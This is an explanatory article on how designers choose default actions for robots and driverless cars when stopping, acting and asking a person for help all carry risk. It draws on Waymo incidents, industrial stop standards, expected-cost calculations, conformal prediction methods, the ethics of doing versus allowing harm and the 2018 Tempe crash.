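# Choosing default actions for robots when both acting and waiting carry risk

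## Why stopping is not always the safe choice

A robot's default action is what it does when it cannot resolve a situation in the time available. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether it will continue, stop, take evasive action or ask a person for help. For factory machines, the default has long been to stop. But robots now also drive on public roads, lift patients and patrol buildings, where stopping can lead to injuries, just as continuing to move can.

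On Saturday 20 December 2025, an outage at the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation before it goes, and it waits for the answer, possibly in a live traffic lane. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a burst of requests created a backlog, and some answers arrived late, which added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed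 out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could mean moving another first. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

It is hard to fault any one of those cars. A short wait before crossing an unlit junction delays the drivers behind by a few seconds and might prevent a crash. The trouble came from many cars following the same rule on the same afternoon and evening. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a human driver settles an unclear situation case by case, while automated vehicles need a trade-off fixed in advance for all of them. They also note that such everyday ambiguities are more common on the road than the life-and-death dilemmas that much of the ethical literature discusses. Waymo had introduced the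 confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, which shifts the default somewhat from asking for confirmation towards going ahead.

### Why factory machines cut the power

The factory rule rests on simple physics. A robot arm injures people mainly with the energy that its motors supply, so a control system that takes away the energy takes away most of the danger. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of doing this, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, gives them in brief:

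- **Category 0:** the control system removes power at once. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop, because the machine then runs down without its motors to slow it.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to rest in an orderly, controlled manner, and only then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to rest under control and the drives keep their power afterwards.

*Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for stopping a machine when there is danger, but not category 2, presumably because a fault could restart a motor that still has power. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, states that a stop function must take priority over a start function, and a category 0 stop over the other stops. The designer still has to choose the category based on a risk evaluation of the particular machine. A heavy arm that coasts a long way after a power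 cut may be safer with category 1, in which the motors brake the arm.

Typically, a sensor at the edge of the robot's working area detects someone entering and signals the controller. According to the *Protective stop and emergency stop* section of its manual, ABB's IRC5 robot controller responds to this signal in automatic mode with a category 1 stop by default. The servo motors stop the arm, and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

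Stopping a machine is safe only if people stay out of reach until it has come to rest. *Definitions*, a page of Schneider Electric's documentation for machine builders, warns operators to let nobody into the zone of operation while a machine coasts down, and tells them to fit interlocks where people could be at risk. Stopping is also safe only if nobody depends on the machine's motion, a condition that manuals hardly need to mention. If a welding arm stops unnecessarily over a half-finished car body, the plant loses some production, but if it fails to stop when it should, somebody may lose a hand. The designer can therefore make the machine halt at the slightest doubt.

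### Where the factory assumption fails

If a driverless car's software halts it in the middle lane of a motorway, stopping removes the danger from its own speed but not from the speed of other traffic. Drivers behind have to see the car, realise that it is standing still and find a way round it, and its passengers are at risk if they fail. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual stopping routine for driverless vehicles assumes the surroundings will be able to adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. Often they can, but an ambulance crew with only one usable lane may be unable to get past a car stopped in it.

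When a robot is holding a patient, its motors may be carrying the person's weight, so the power cut in a category 0 stop could drop them. In the first moments, such a robot needs something closer to a category 2 stop, which keeps the motors powered at standstill, although wenglor excludes category 2 from emergency use. Even a powered stop is only a temporary measure, since a frail person cannot stay suspended in a robot's arms for long.

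When a guard robot is beside someone under attack, the danger does not come from the robot. Shutting it down does not stop the attacker, and may remove a camera, a light and a means of calling for help. Stepping in is also risky, because the robot's software may have mistaken horseplay for an assault, and a heavy machine that moves in on the wrong person does harm. But a designer who makes standing still the default for this robot accepts a risk to the victim.

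A safe state is one in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk, and the machine does not have to be unpowered and stationary. When it does stop, where it stops matters. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, describes the stable, stopped state a vehicle enters when it cannot complete a trip. In its examples, a vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder before stopping, while a slow urban shuttle with damage to its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might stop where it is.

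### False alarms and misses

A robot gives a false alarm when it acts on a danger that isn't there, as when a car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag. A miss is a failure to act on a real danger, as when a car keeps driving towards a child. In a fenced-off factory cell, the designer can accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But on the road, a false alarm can itself block an ambulance or cause a crash, so the designer has to take both kinds of error into account.

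The San Francisco blackout mostly showed the harm that too much waiting can do, but on 6 November 2026 a driverless Waymo began to move when it should have waited. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the I-280 freeway while it cleared debris, and the car came up to the stopped line. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitates. Officers closed the gap, and the car settled back into the lane. Two weeks later the company recalled its robotaxis for a software update, citing trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

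When a power cut puts traffic lights out, it helps if a self-driving car crosses junctions more decisively, but the same behaviour is a fault when a police officer is standing in the junction directing traffic. No single caution setting suits both situations, so the software has to tell them apart, or a person has to do so in time.

### Who responds when a driving system cannot continue

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, including steering, speed control, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) excludes choices such as the destination from that task. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The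 fallback is the response that a person or the system must make when a fault prevents normal operation or the vehicle leaves its ODD. The person may resume driving, or either the person or the system may stop the vehicle.

Default actions also apply outside fallback. Waymo says its cars could handle dark traffic signals but sometimes requested confirmation, so a car could have been waiting at one of those junctions without having a fault or leaving its operational design domain. In this kind of help, called remote assistance, a person elsewhere provides information or advice while the automated driving system keeps controlling the vehicle.

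The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver drives or supervises throughout and handles any failure. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives under defined conditions but relies on a person for fallback. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks that person to take over. If nobody responds for a prolonged period, the vehicle may have a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its own path. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform the fallback without a person, within a defined domain at Level 4 and wherever a human could drive at Level 5. The September 2026 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, includes this difference in its short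 descriptions of the levels, where human driving is "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3 and "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4.

### Three time scales

Which of these responses a robot can use depends on how much time it has. For road vehicles, it helps to separate three approximate spans of time. The distances below assume that a car holds its speed, travelling about 14 metres per second at 50 km/h and about 36 metres per second at 130 km/h.

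| What has to happen | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an imminent collision | under 2 seconds | under 28 m | under 72 m |
| Hand over to a driver in the vehicle | about 10 seconds | 139 m | 361 m |
| Get a remote answer, or stand in a lane | 30 seconds | 417 m | 1.1 km |
| The same, with a slower answer | 2 minutes | 1.7 km | 4.3 km |

A vehicle within two seconds of a collision has no time to consult anyone. It has to brake, steer or continue using what its sensors have already detected. Automatic emergency braking works on this timescale in ordinary cars. SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

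Ten seconds is enough for some handovers to a person in the driver's seat, but at motorway speed the car travels more than a third of a kilometre in that time. The system has to keep driving safely over that distance, because switching off when it issues the handover request would leave the car without a driver.

A remote operator can take tens of seconds or minutes to answer. A car on a motorway usually cannot hold its speed for that long while in doubt, so it slows down or stops, and the distances in the table then apply to the traffic behind it. A vehicle doing 130 km/h that is a kilometre away when the car stops will reach it in about 28 seconds, which may well be before anyone has answered. Traffic on city streets is slower, but the wait can be far longer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two driverless cars at an intersection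 for 50 minutes and eventually called the police.

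## Comparing the costs of acting, waiting and asking for help

A car at a dark junction can cross now, or it can ask someone first and stand in the lane until the answer comes. Both choices have a cost that a designer can estimate, at least roughly, and the simplest way to pick a default is to compare the two. Let H be the average harm when the robot takes the wrong action, r the robot's chance of being wrong, and h the chance that a human would be wrong. Let c be the cost of each second of waiting and W the expected wait in seconds. Then:

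- cost of acting now = r × H
- cost of asking = h × H + c × W

The robot should ask for help if the benefit of the human's greater accuracy outweighs the harm from the delay.

In this illustrative example, a wrong action does 100 units of harm, and the robot is wrong 2% of the time and a human 0.5% of the time. Each second of waiting adds 0.05 units of expected harm, equivalent to a 1-in-2,000 chance of something as bad as a wrong action, such as a driver running into the back of the stationary car. Acting at once therefore does 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 units of expected harm. If answers take 10 seconds on average, asking does 0.005 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0, so the robot should ask. The two options are equally harmful when the average wait is (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 30 seconds. With an average wait of a minute, asking does 3.5 units of expected harm, so a robot that always asks does more harm than one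 that never asks, even though the human makes a quarter as many mistakes.

A robot can also wait without asking anyone, in case the situation clears up by itself. A pedestrian at the kerb may walk off, or a van may move and uncover the view. The same formula applies if h stands for the robot's own chance of being wrong after a better look, and W for the time until it gets one. But waiting is only worthwhile if the robot is likely to learn something. For example, waiting a minute at a traffic light without power is unlikely to help, because the light will probably still be dark.

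### When to stop waiting

The average wait can be misleading when a few requests take far longer than the rest. Suppose that 80% of requests reach a free operator and are answered in an average of 10 seconds, while the other 20% join a queue and take an average of 120 seconds. Within each group, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an answer in the next second stays the same however long the robot has waited. The overall mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 120 = 32 seconds, so asking and then waiting indefinitely costs 0.5 + 0.05 × 32 = 2.1, slightly more than acting at once. A better option is to ask, then act alone if no answer has come by a deadline.

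To find the deadline, consider one further second of waiting. It costs 0.05. If the answer arrives during that second, the expected harm falls from 2.0 to 0.5, a benefit of 1.5. So the robot should wait as long as the chance of an answer in the next second, times 1.5, is more than 0.05. In other words, the chance has to be better than 1 in 30. After t seconds without an answer, the chance per second is

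[0.8 × (1/10) × e^(−t/10) + 0.2 × (1/120) × e^(−t/120)] ÷ [0.8 × e^(−t/10) + 0.2 × e^(−t/120)]

The numerator is the rate at which answers arrive at time t, and the denominator is the share of requests still open. At the start, the chance of an answer is about 8% per second. It falls over time because the longer a request goes unanswered, the more likely it is to be in the queue, where the chance is below 1% per second. It reaches 1 in 30 per second at t = (120/11) × ln(32/3), or about 26 seconds. By then, the probability that the request is in the queue has risen from 20% to 73%, and the expected remaining wait is about 90 seconds.

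| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2.00 |
| Asks, gives up after 10 seconds | 1.57 |
| Asks, gives up after 26 seconds | 1.43 |
| Asks, gives up after 60 seconds | 1.56 |
| Asks, gives up after 120 seconds | 1.77 |
| Asks, waits indefinitely | 2.10 |

With the 26-second deadline, the robot acts alone on about 22% of its requests. The cost changes fairly little around the best deadline, so a designer who knows only roughly how quickly drivers or remote operators respond can still choose a useful one. Having no deadline at all raises the cost much more than choosing one that is slightly too short or too long.

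If every request had the same exponential wait with a mean of 10 seconds, the robot should never give up, because the chance of an answer in the next second would always be about 1 in 10 and the robot would learn nothing from silence. A deadline makes sense when silence is informative, as in the example, or when each second of waiting is worse than the one before, as it might be when an ambulance is coming up behind.

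### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Computer scientists studied this problem well before robotaxis existed, under the name adjustable autonomy, meaning that a system varies how much it decides for itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, an office assistant they ran at the University of Southern California. Each user had a program called Friday that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. Friday could ask the user, who usually had better information but might not reply, and colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room in the meantime. Nobody's safety was at risk, but the problem has the same parts as the one at the junction.

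The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to hand over a decision, then waited indefinitely for the answer. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted alone, but this led to new mistakes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third, applying a rule it had learned, postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The time-out was the same whether a wrong decision would be trivial or serious, whereas under the expected-cost rule a larger H justifies a longer wait.

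Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. For example, H(5)A means the human has control for up to five minutes, and if no decision comes, the agent (here Friday) takes control back and decides. A third kind of step, D, changes the arrangements to reduce the harm from waiting, for example by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, though this annoys people somewhat. To value a strategy, the model considers each moment at which an answer could arrive. It subtracts a penalty for the wait up to then from the quality of the decision, multiplies the result by the probability of an answer at that moment, and adds up the results over all moments. The researchers modelled response times as exponentially distributed, with a mean of five minutes for users at their workstations, an hour for users on a handheld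 device, and two days for the question of whether to give a presentation.

They also showed that an agent that has handed over a decision should eventually take it back if, at some moment, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the human's advantage in decision quality. If the chance of a response stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. The example with a single mean response time of 10 seconds gave the same result.

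For a car, the nearest thing to a D step is to pull over before waiting. Suppose, again for illustration, that pulling over has a cost of 0.3 and reduces the cost of waiting from 0.05 to 0.01 per second. A car that pulls over at once and then waits as long as necessary has an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01 × 32 = 1.12. This is lower than the 1.43 from the best deadline, and the car never has to act on its own judgement. If there is a safe place to stop nearby, reducing the cost of waiting can help more than choosing the best deadline.

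Ten users relied on their Friday programs, which monitored nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000. For most users, about half of the meetings moved, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. After planned strategies replaced the fixed time-out, none of the earlier serious mistakes recurred, and the remaining errors were typically requests that came a few minutes too early. This was an office trial without a control group, and the researchers admit that subjective feedback makes it hard to say whether the choices were optimal. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. People can adapt to a default in this way, which changes the numbers the designer used to calculate it.

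Scerri and colleagues also generated random teams of decision-makers by computer and looked for the best strategy for each team. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the penalty for waiting was very small, it was usually best to give the decision to the most competent party and leave it with them. When the penalty rose quickly, it was mostly best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act. In a separate test of Friday's planning software, the software asked for help in the most situations when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate. If the penalty was small, a mistake did little damage, and if it was very large, the software could safely decide against postponing without asking.

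### A default computed before take-off

Pilots have long used a default of this kind. Before each flight of a larger multi-engine aircraft, the crew has a take-off decision speed, or V1. This is the highest speed at which they can begin to reject the take-off and still stop before the end of the runway. If they recognise an emergency at or above V1, they continue the take-off. Stopping and continuing can both kill people, and the pilots have no time to work out which is more dangerous.

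The calculation uses the aircraft's weight, thrust and configuration, and the condition of the runway. In the balanced case, V1 is the speed at which the distance needed to take off with an engine out equals the distance needed to accelerate to V1 and then stop. Below about 80 knots, crews will reject a take-off even for a minor fault, but between that speed and V1 they stop only for a serious one, such as an engine failure. This fits the expected-cost rule, since stopping becomes more dangerous as speed rises and therefore needs a better reason.

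A robot can use the same approach. Friday's planning software worked out the best action for each of 2,800 possible states for each meeting in advance, so it only had to look up the right one when needed. A car could similarly store different deadlines for a motorway lane, a quiet side street and a level crossing. Recognising which deadline applies is the difficult part. A flight crew can read its speed from an instrument and knows the length of the runway, but a car has no instrument for determining whether the man in the junction is a police officer.

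### How a robot can tell that it should ask

The robot needs some way to arrive at the 2% in the example. A robot's software usually produces a confidence score, but that score may have little relation to how often the robot is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such scores into sets of plausible answers with a known error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that plan their actions with a large language model. Several later methods build on their system, KnowNo.

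One of their examples is the instruction to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list, and the model then gives each option a probability. Before the robot goes into use, the researchers collect N comparable situations and label the correct step in each. For every one of them they compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step. The score is high when the model thought the right answer unlikely. The threshold q̂ then follows from the error rate ε that the user is willing to accept:

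q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile of the N scores

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 400 situations and an error rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. Ren and colleagues also adjust ε slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 situations they collected. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. If q̂ is 0.7, it keeps the options with a probability of 0.3 or more. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

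The method guarantees that the set contains the correct option at least 1 − ε of the time, provided that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the sets then get larger and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with the weaker GPT-3.5, the robot's plans still met the 85% target, but the share of situations in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%. In a test with a 75% target, a physical arm sorting toy food completed 74% of the tasks, asking for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the runs. When it never asked for help, it completed 38% of the tasks.

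These results don't include how long people took to answer, because the method has no penalty for waiting, and it doesn't account for the severity of harm either. Suppose the robot is 70% sure of one option and 30% sure of another, and both are in the set. If the worst outcome is a toy in the wrong bowl, with a harm of 1, acting has an expected harm of 0.3. A 10-second wait has a penalty of about 0.5 in the units of the earlier example, so the robot should act. If the harm is 100, the expected harm of acting is 30 and the robot should certainly ask. KnowNo would have the robot ask in both cases. A designer could set a lower ε for more dangerous tasks, and a 2026 review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures have different consequences.

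Very low error rates need a lot of labelled data. The formula only works if the number of labelled situations, N, is at least 1/ε − 1, where ε is the error rate. With fewer situations, the rounded number in the formula exceeds N, so every option stays in the set and the robot always asks for help. The minimum is 49 situations for a 2% error rate and 999,999 for an error rate of one in a million. Labelling 400 multi-step examples for KnowNo took about four hours.

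The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot can meet its 85% target while being wrong nearly every time in one rare kind of situation, possibly the one in which somebody gets hurt. The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the correct answer whenever it is among the options. When a task has several steps, each action affects what the robot meets next, so the situations are no longer independent. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, using the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step in the sequence.

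### Newer methods for deciding when to ask

KnowNo assumes that the robot can physically carry out whichever step it picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates 10 candidate motions, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always one of the options. If the conformal set contains a single motion, the robot executes it. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls and correct the movement, and later learns from the correction.

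In tests with a target of 85%, the sets contained the correct options at least that often. The calibrated system raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version. It also needed less physical help in a cup-sorting task, where people corrected the robot's arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched and intervened when they saw fit, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its control software disagreed. The researchers count a clarifying question as a single step of human effort, since answering is easier than steering an arm. This measure includes the human's work but not the time the robot spends waiting.

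Another way to save time is to consult a second machine before asking a person. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) presents a method for translating everyday-language instructions into formal logic. When one language model is unsure, the software queries a second, keeps only the options that both rate as plausible, and asks a person only if more than one remains. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses complete runs of a task to test each possible threshold for asking an expert, so it measures whether the task succeeds rather than whether each step was right. This matters because a small doubt early in a task may be harmless, or may put the robot in a position from which it cannot recover.

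A robot can also use the results of earlier requests to learn when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated exploration runs to train a system to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. They then had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors, in three 10-minute sessions each, while checking the objects it had detected. The comparison system raised an alert whenever the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned system cut the average number of alerts from 17.0 to 10.7 and increased the explored area from 596 to 678 square metres, and participants reported a lower workload. Average recovery time after an alert fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

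Unlike KnowNo, this system accounts for lost time, because training penalised every step in which the robot explored nothing new. But the training measured success in square metres explored, and a stuck robot on an exploration site endangers nobody. People also answered immediately in the simulated tests, so the tests left out the delay that makes asking for help risky on a road.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, come closest to the expected-cost rule. They study a simulated arm that has just failed at a task and must either repair the failure based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1 and a question costs 3. A wrong repair costs 10, plus 1 for the correct repair that must follow. The simulated person is right 80% of the time, gives a useless answer such as "hard to say from here" 15% of the time, and is wrong 5% of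 the time. The arm should therefore ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4, while at 80% acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. If a question costs only 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If it costs 10, the arm should never ask.

None of the six open vision-language models in the study behaved like this. Several asked in every episode regardless of the cost of asking, and one asked in only 19–29% of episodes, even when that cost was low. The models' stated confidence was also uninformative. One model reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another reported 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence. These were fairly small models, with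 7 to 16 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current ones, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow with any model.

Two of their other findings directly affect the terms of the rule. Force data from the arm identified the cause of a slip with 99% accuracy, while no method based on camera images got above 55%. When the penalty for asking was high, reading the force data was the better choice for four of the six models. The wording of the human's answer also mattered. One model's success after asking fell from 79% to 54% when the simulated person described what they had seen instead of naming one of the listed causes, so h should include the chance that the robot misunderstands a correct answer.

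### When nobody knows the probabilities

A designer often does not know whether a robot is wrong 2% of the time or 0.2%. They can still use the rule, because it only requires knowing whether the error rate is above or below a threshold. In the example with a 10-second wait, asking costs 1.0, so asking is better when the robot's error rate is above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the designer needs about 300 representative trials with no errors. If the threshold were one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 such trials, which is rarely practical outside simulation.

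Under such uncertainty, a robot that considered only worst cases would never ask for help, even though asking halves the expected loss in the example. The worst outcome of acting is a harm of 100, while the worst outcome of asking is a harm of 100 plus the loss from waiting, because the human can be wrong too.

It helps to know which uncertain estimate could change the decision. If the human's error rate is 1%, twice what the designer thought, asking costs 1.5 and is still better than acting. But acting is clearly better if the mean wait is 60 seconds instead of 10. During the San Francisco blackout, waits grew because so many cars were asking for help at once. A designer who measures the mean wait on an ordinary day will therefore underestimate it for a day when many robots need help at once.

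These calculations don't cover situations that nobody anticipated. The robot may give a confident score to something it has never encountered, and neither its test results nor its calibration set will include the case. This is a reason to keep the harm from waiting low wherever possible, because a robot that can wait safely depends less on these estimates.

### Who bears the risk

The rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. At a dark junction, the passenger, who chose to ride in the car, gains if it crosses quickly, while a pedestrian who made no such choice bears much of the risk if it crosses when it shouldn't. The drivers behind are delayed if it waits.

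Suryana and colleagues put a milder conflict of this kind to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether a car that can no longer avoid a crash should put its owner first or minimise total harm. Surveys suggest that people want both. Scharding, in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, discusses a finding that respondents wanted driverless cars to kill fewer people, but would not buy one that would kill them to spare a larger number. She rejects the assumption, common in this debate, that killing one person to save several is ethical, and argues for a solution based on proportional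 risk.

Designers can build concern for bystanders into the rule by giving harm to them more weight, for example by counting it double. If a wrong action would hit pedestrians and waiting only bothers the passenger, the weighted harm is 4.0 for acting and 1.0 plus the harm from waiting for asking, and the break-even wait doubles from 30 to 60 seconds. If a wrong action would hurt only the passenger but a stopped car endangers the traffic behind, each second of waiting adds 0.10 and the break-even wait falls to 15 seconds. Extra concern for bystanders can therefore make a robot more or less willing to wait, depending on whether acting or waiting puts them at risk.

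### Harm done and harm allowed

The rule also treats harm the same whether the robot causes it or fails to prevent it. Many people would object that pushing someone into a river seems worse than failing to pull them out, even if they drown either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* says that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, while almost all their opponents disagree. It adds that if there is no difference, there is no objection to bombing civilians where that would minimise total deaths.

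Defenders of the distinction argue that a person's body belongs to that person, and that nobody may use or damage it just because the overall outcome would be better. Critics reply that this may show why morality needs some limits, but not why the limits should apply to doing harm in particular. The disagreement can change what a robot does. Suppose that harm done by moving counts double and harm from waiting counts once. As with the pedestrians, the break-even wait rises to 60 seconds. If the mean wait is 50 seconds, the robot will now ask, because the weighted expected harm is 4.0 for acting and 3.5 for asking. Without the weights, however, asking has an expected harm of 3.0 and acting only 2.0. A consequentialist would object that more people get hurt so that the robot does less of the harm itself. A defender of the distinction would answer that a constraint against doing harm is supposed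 to hold even when breaking it would reduce the total.

Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* examines what constraints against doing harm mean for driverless cars. She summarizes the argument in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, published by Justice Everywhere. She holds that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally, but that applying it to self-driving cars requires care because they are very different from human agents. People choose a car's default months before the car acts on it. Programming a car to wait is as deliberate as programming it to go, so it is not obvious that the company merely allows the harm from waiting.

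The line between doing and allowing harm is also hard to draw on the road. A car that drives on and hits someone does harm, and a guard robot that stands by during an assault allows it. But a car that stops across the only open lane and holds up an ambulance has created an obstacle, so it arguably does harm by standing still. A moving car that fails to brake is also hard to classify, because it allows a harm that it set in motion. Philosophers call this allowing oneself to have done harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's argument that attempts to distinguish such cases from merely allowing harm tend to make them equivalent to doing harm, while attempts to distinguish them from doing harm tend to make them equivalent to merely allowing it.

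An absolute ban on doing harm would keep any robot from moving, because every trip carries some risk. In practice, a designer would have to forbid particular actions, such as entering a crossing while someone may be on it, and let the expected-cost rule decide among the rest. Scerri and colleagues' software already let users forbid Friday from taking certain actions in certain situations, however favourable the calculation looked. When the prohibitions ruled out every action in a situation, the planner had to avoid that situation. For example, a car that may neither cross an unclear junction nor block the lane in front of it would have to take another route.

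## Braking, steering or continuing in the last seconds before a collision

To decide within two seconds whether to brake, steer or continue, a car's software first groups the camera, radar and lidar readings into objects and estimates each object's position and speed. It then classifies each object, for example as a vehicle or pedestrian, predicts its path, and checks whether that path crosses the car's own. If it does, the software divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. Every step adds some uncertainty, so the result is a probability p that the car will hit something unless it brakes.

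The expected-cost rule turns this probability into a threshold. If M is the harm from not braking for a real obstacle and F is the harm from braking hard for nothing, then braking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 100 and F is 0.5. The car should brake as soon as p exceeds 0.5%. If a lorry is following closely, F might be 5, and the threshold rises to almost 5%. The threshold therefore depends on what is behind the car as well as what is in front.

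A car that brakes at the slightest doubt can brake for nothing far more often than for a real danger, because emergencies are rare and harmless objects are everywhere. If a car passes 100 signs, shadows and parked vehicles per kilometre and meets one real emergency every 100,000 km, it passes 10 million harmless objects per emergency. If its software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a danger, the car brakes for nothing 100 times for every real emergency. Engineers can reduce this number by requiring several detections in a row, but software that mistakes a shadow for a danger will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later, and each extra detection takes time.

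### The price of another look

A car is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, towards an object 30 m ahead, and its brakes can decelerate it at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, which gives 16.7² / 14, or about 20 m. If the car brakes immediately, it stops 10 m short of the object. If it waits one second before braking, it travels 16.7 m, has 13.3 m left, and hits the object at √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 13.3) = 9.5 m/s, or about 34 km/h.

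| Wait before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | none, stops just short |
| 0.7 s | 17 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 24 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 34 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 52 km/h |
| 1.8 s | 60 km/h |

The car can wait 0.6 seconds before braking and still avoid the collision, so the software can use that time to check again. If the car brakes a tenth of a second later than that, it hits the object at 17 km/h. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 35 m to stop and will hit the object even if it brakes at once.

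### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 71 km/h and was more than 100 m away. That was ample time to stop. These are the changes that investigators found in the car's data:

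| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
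| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

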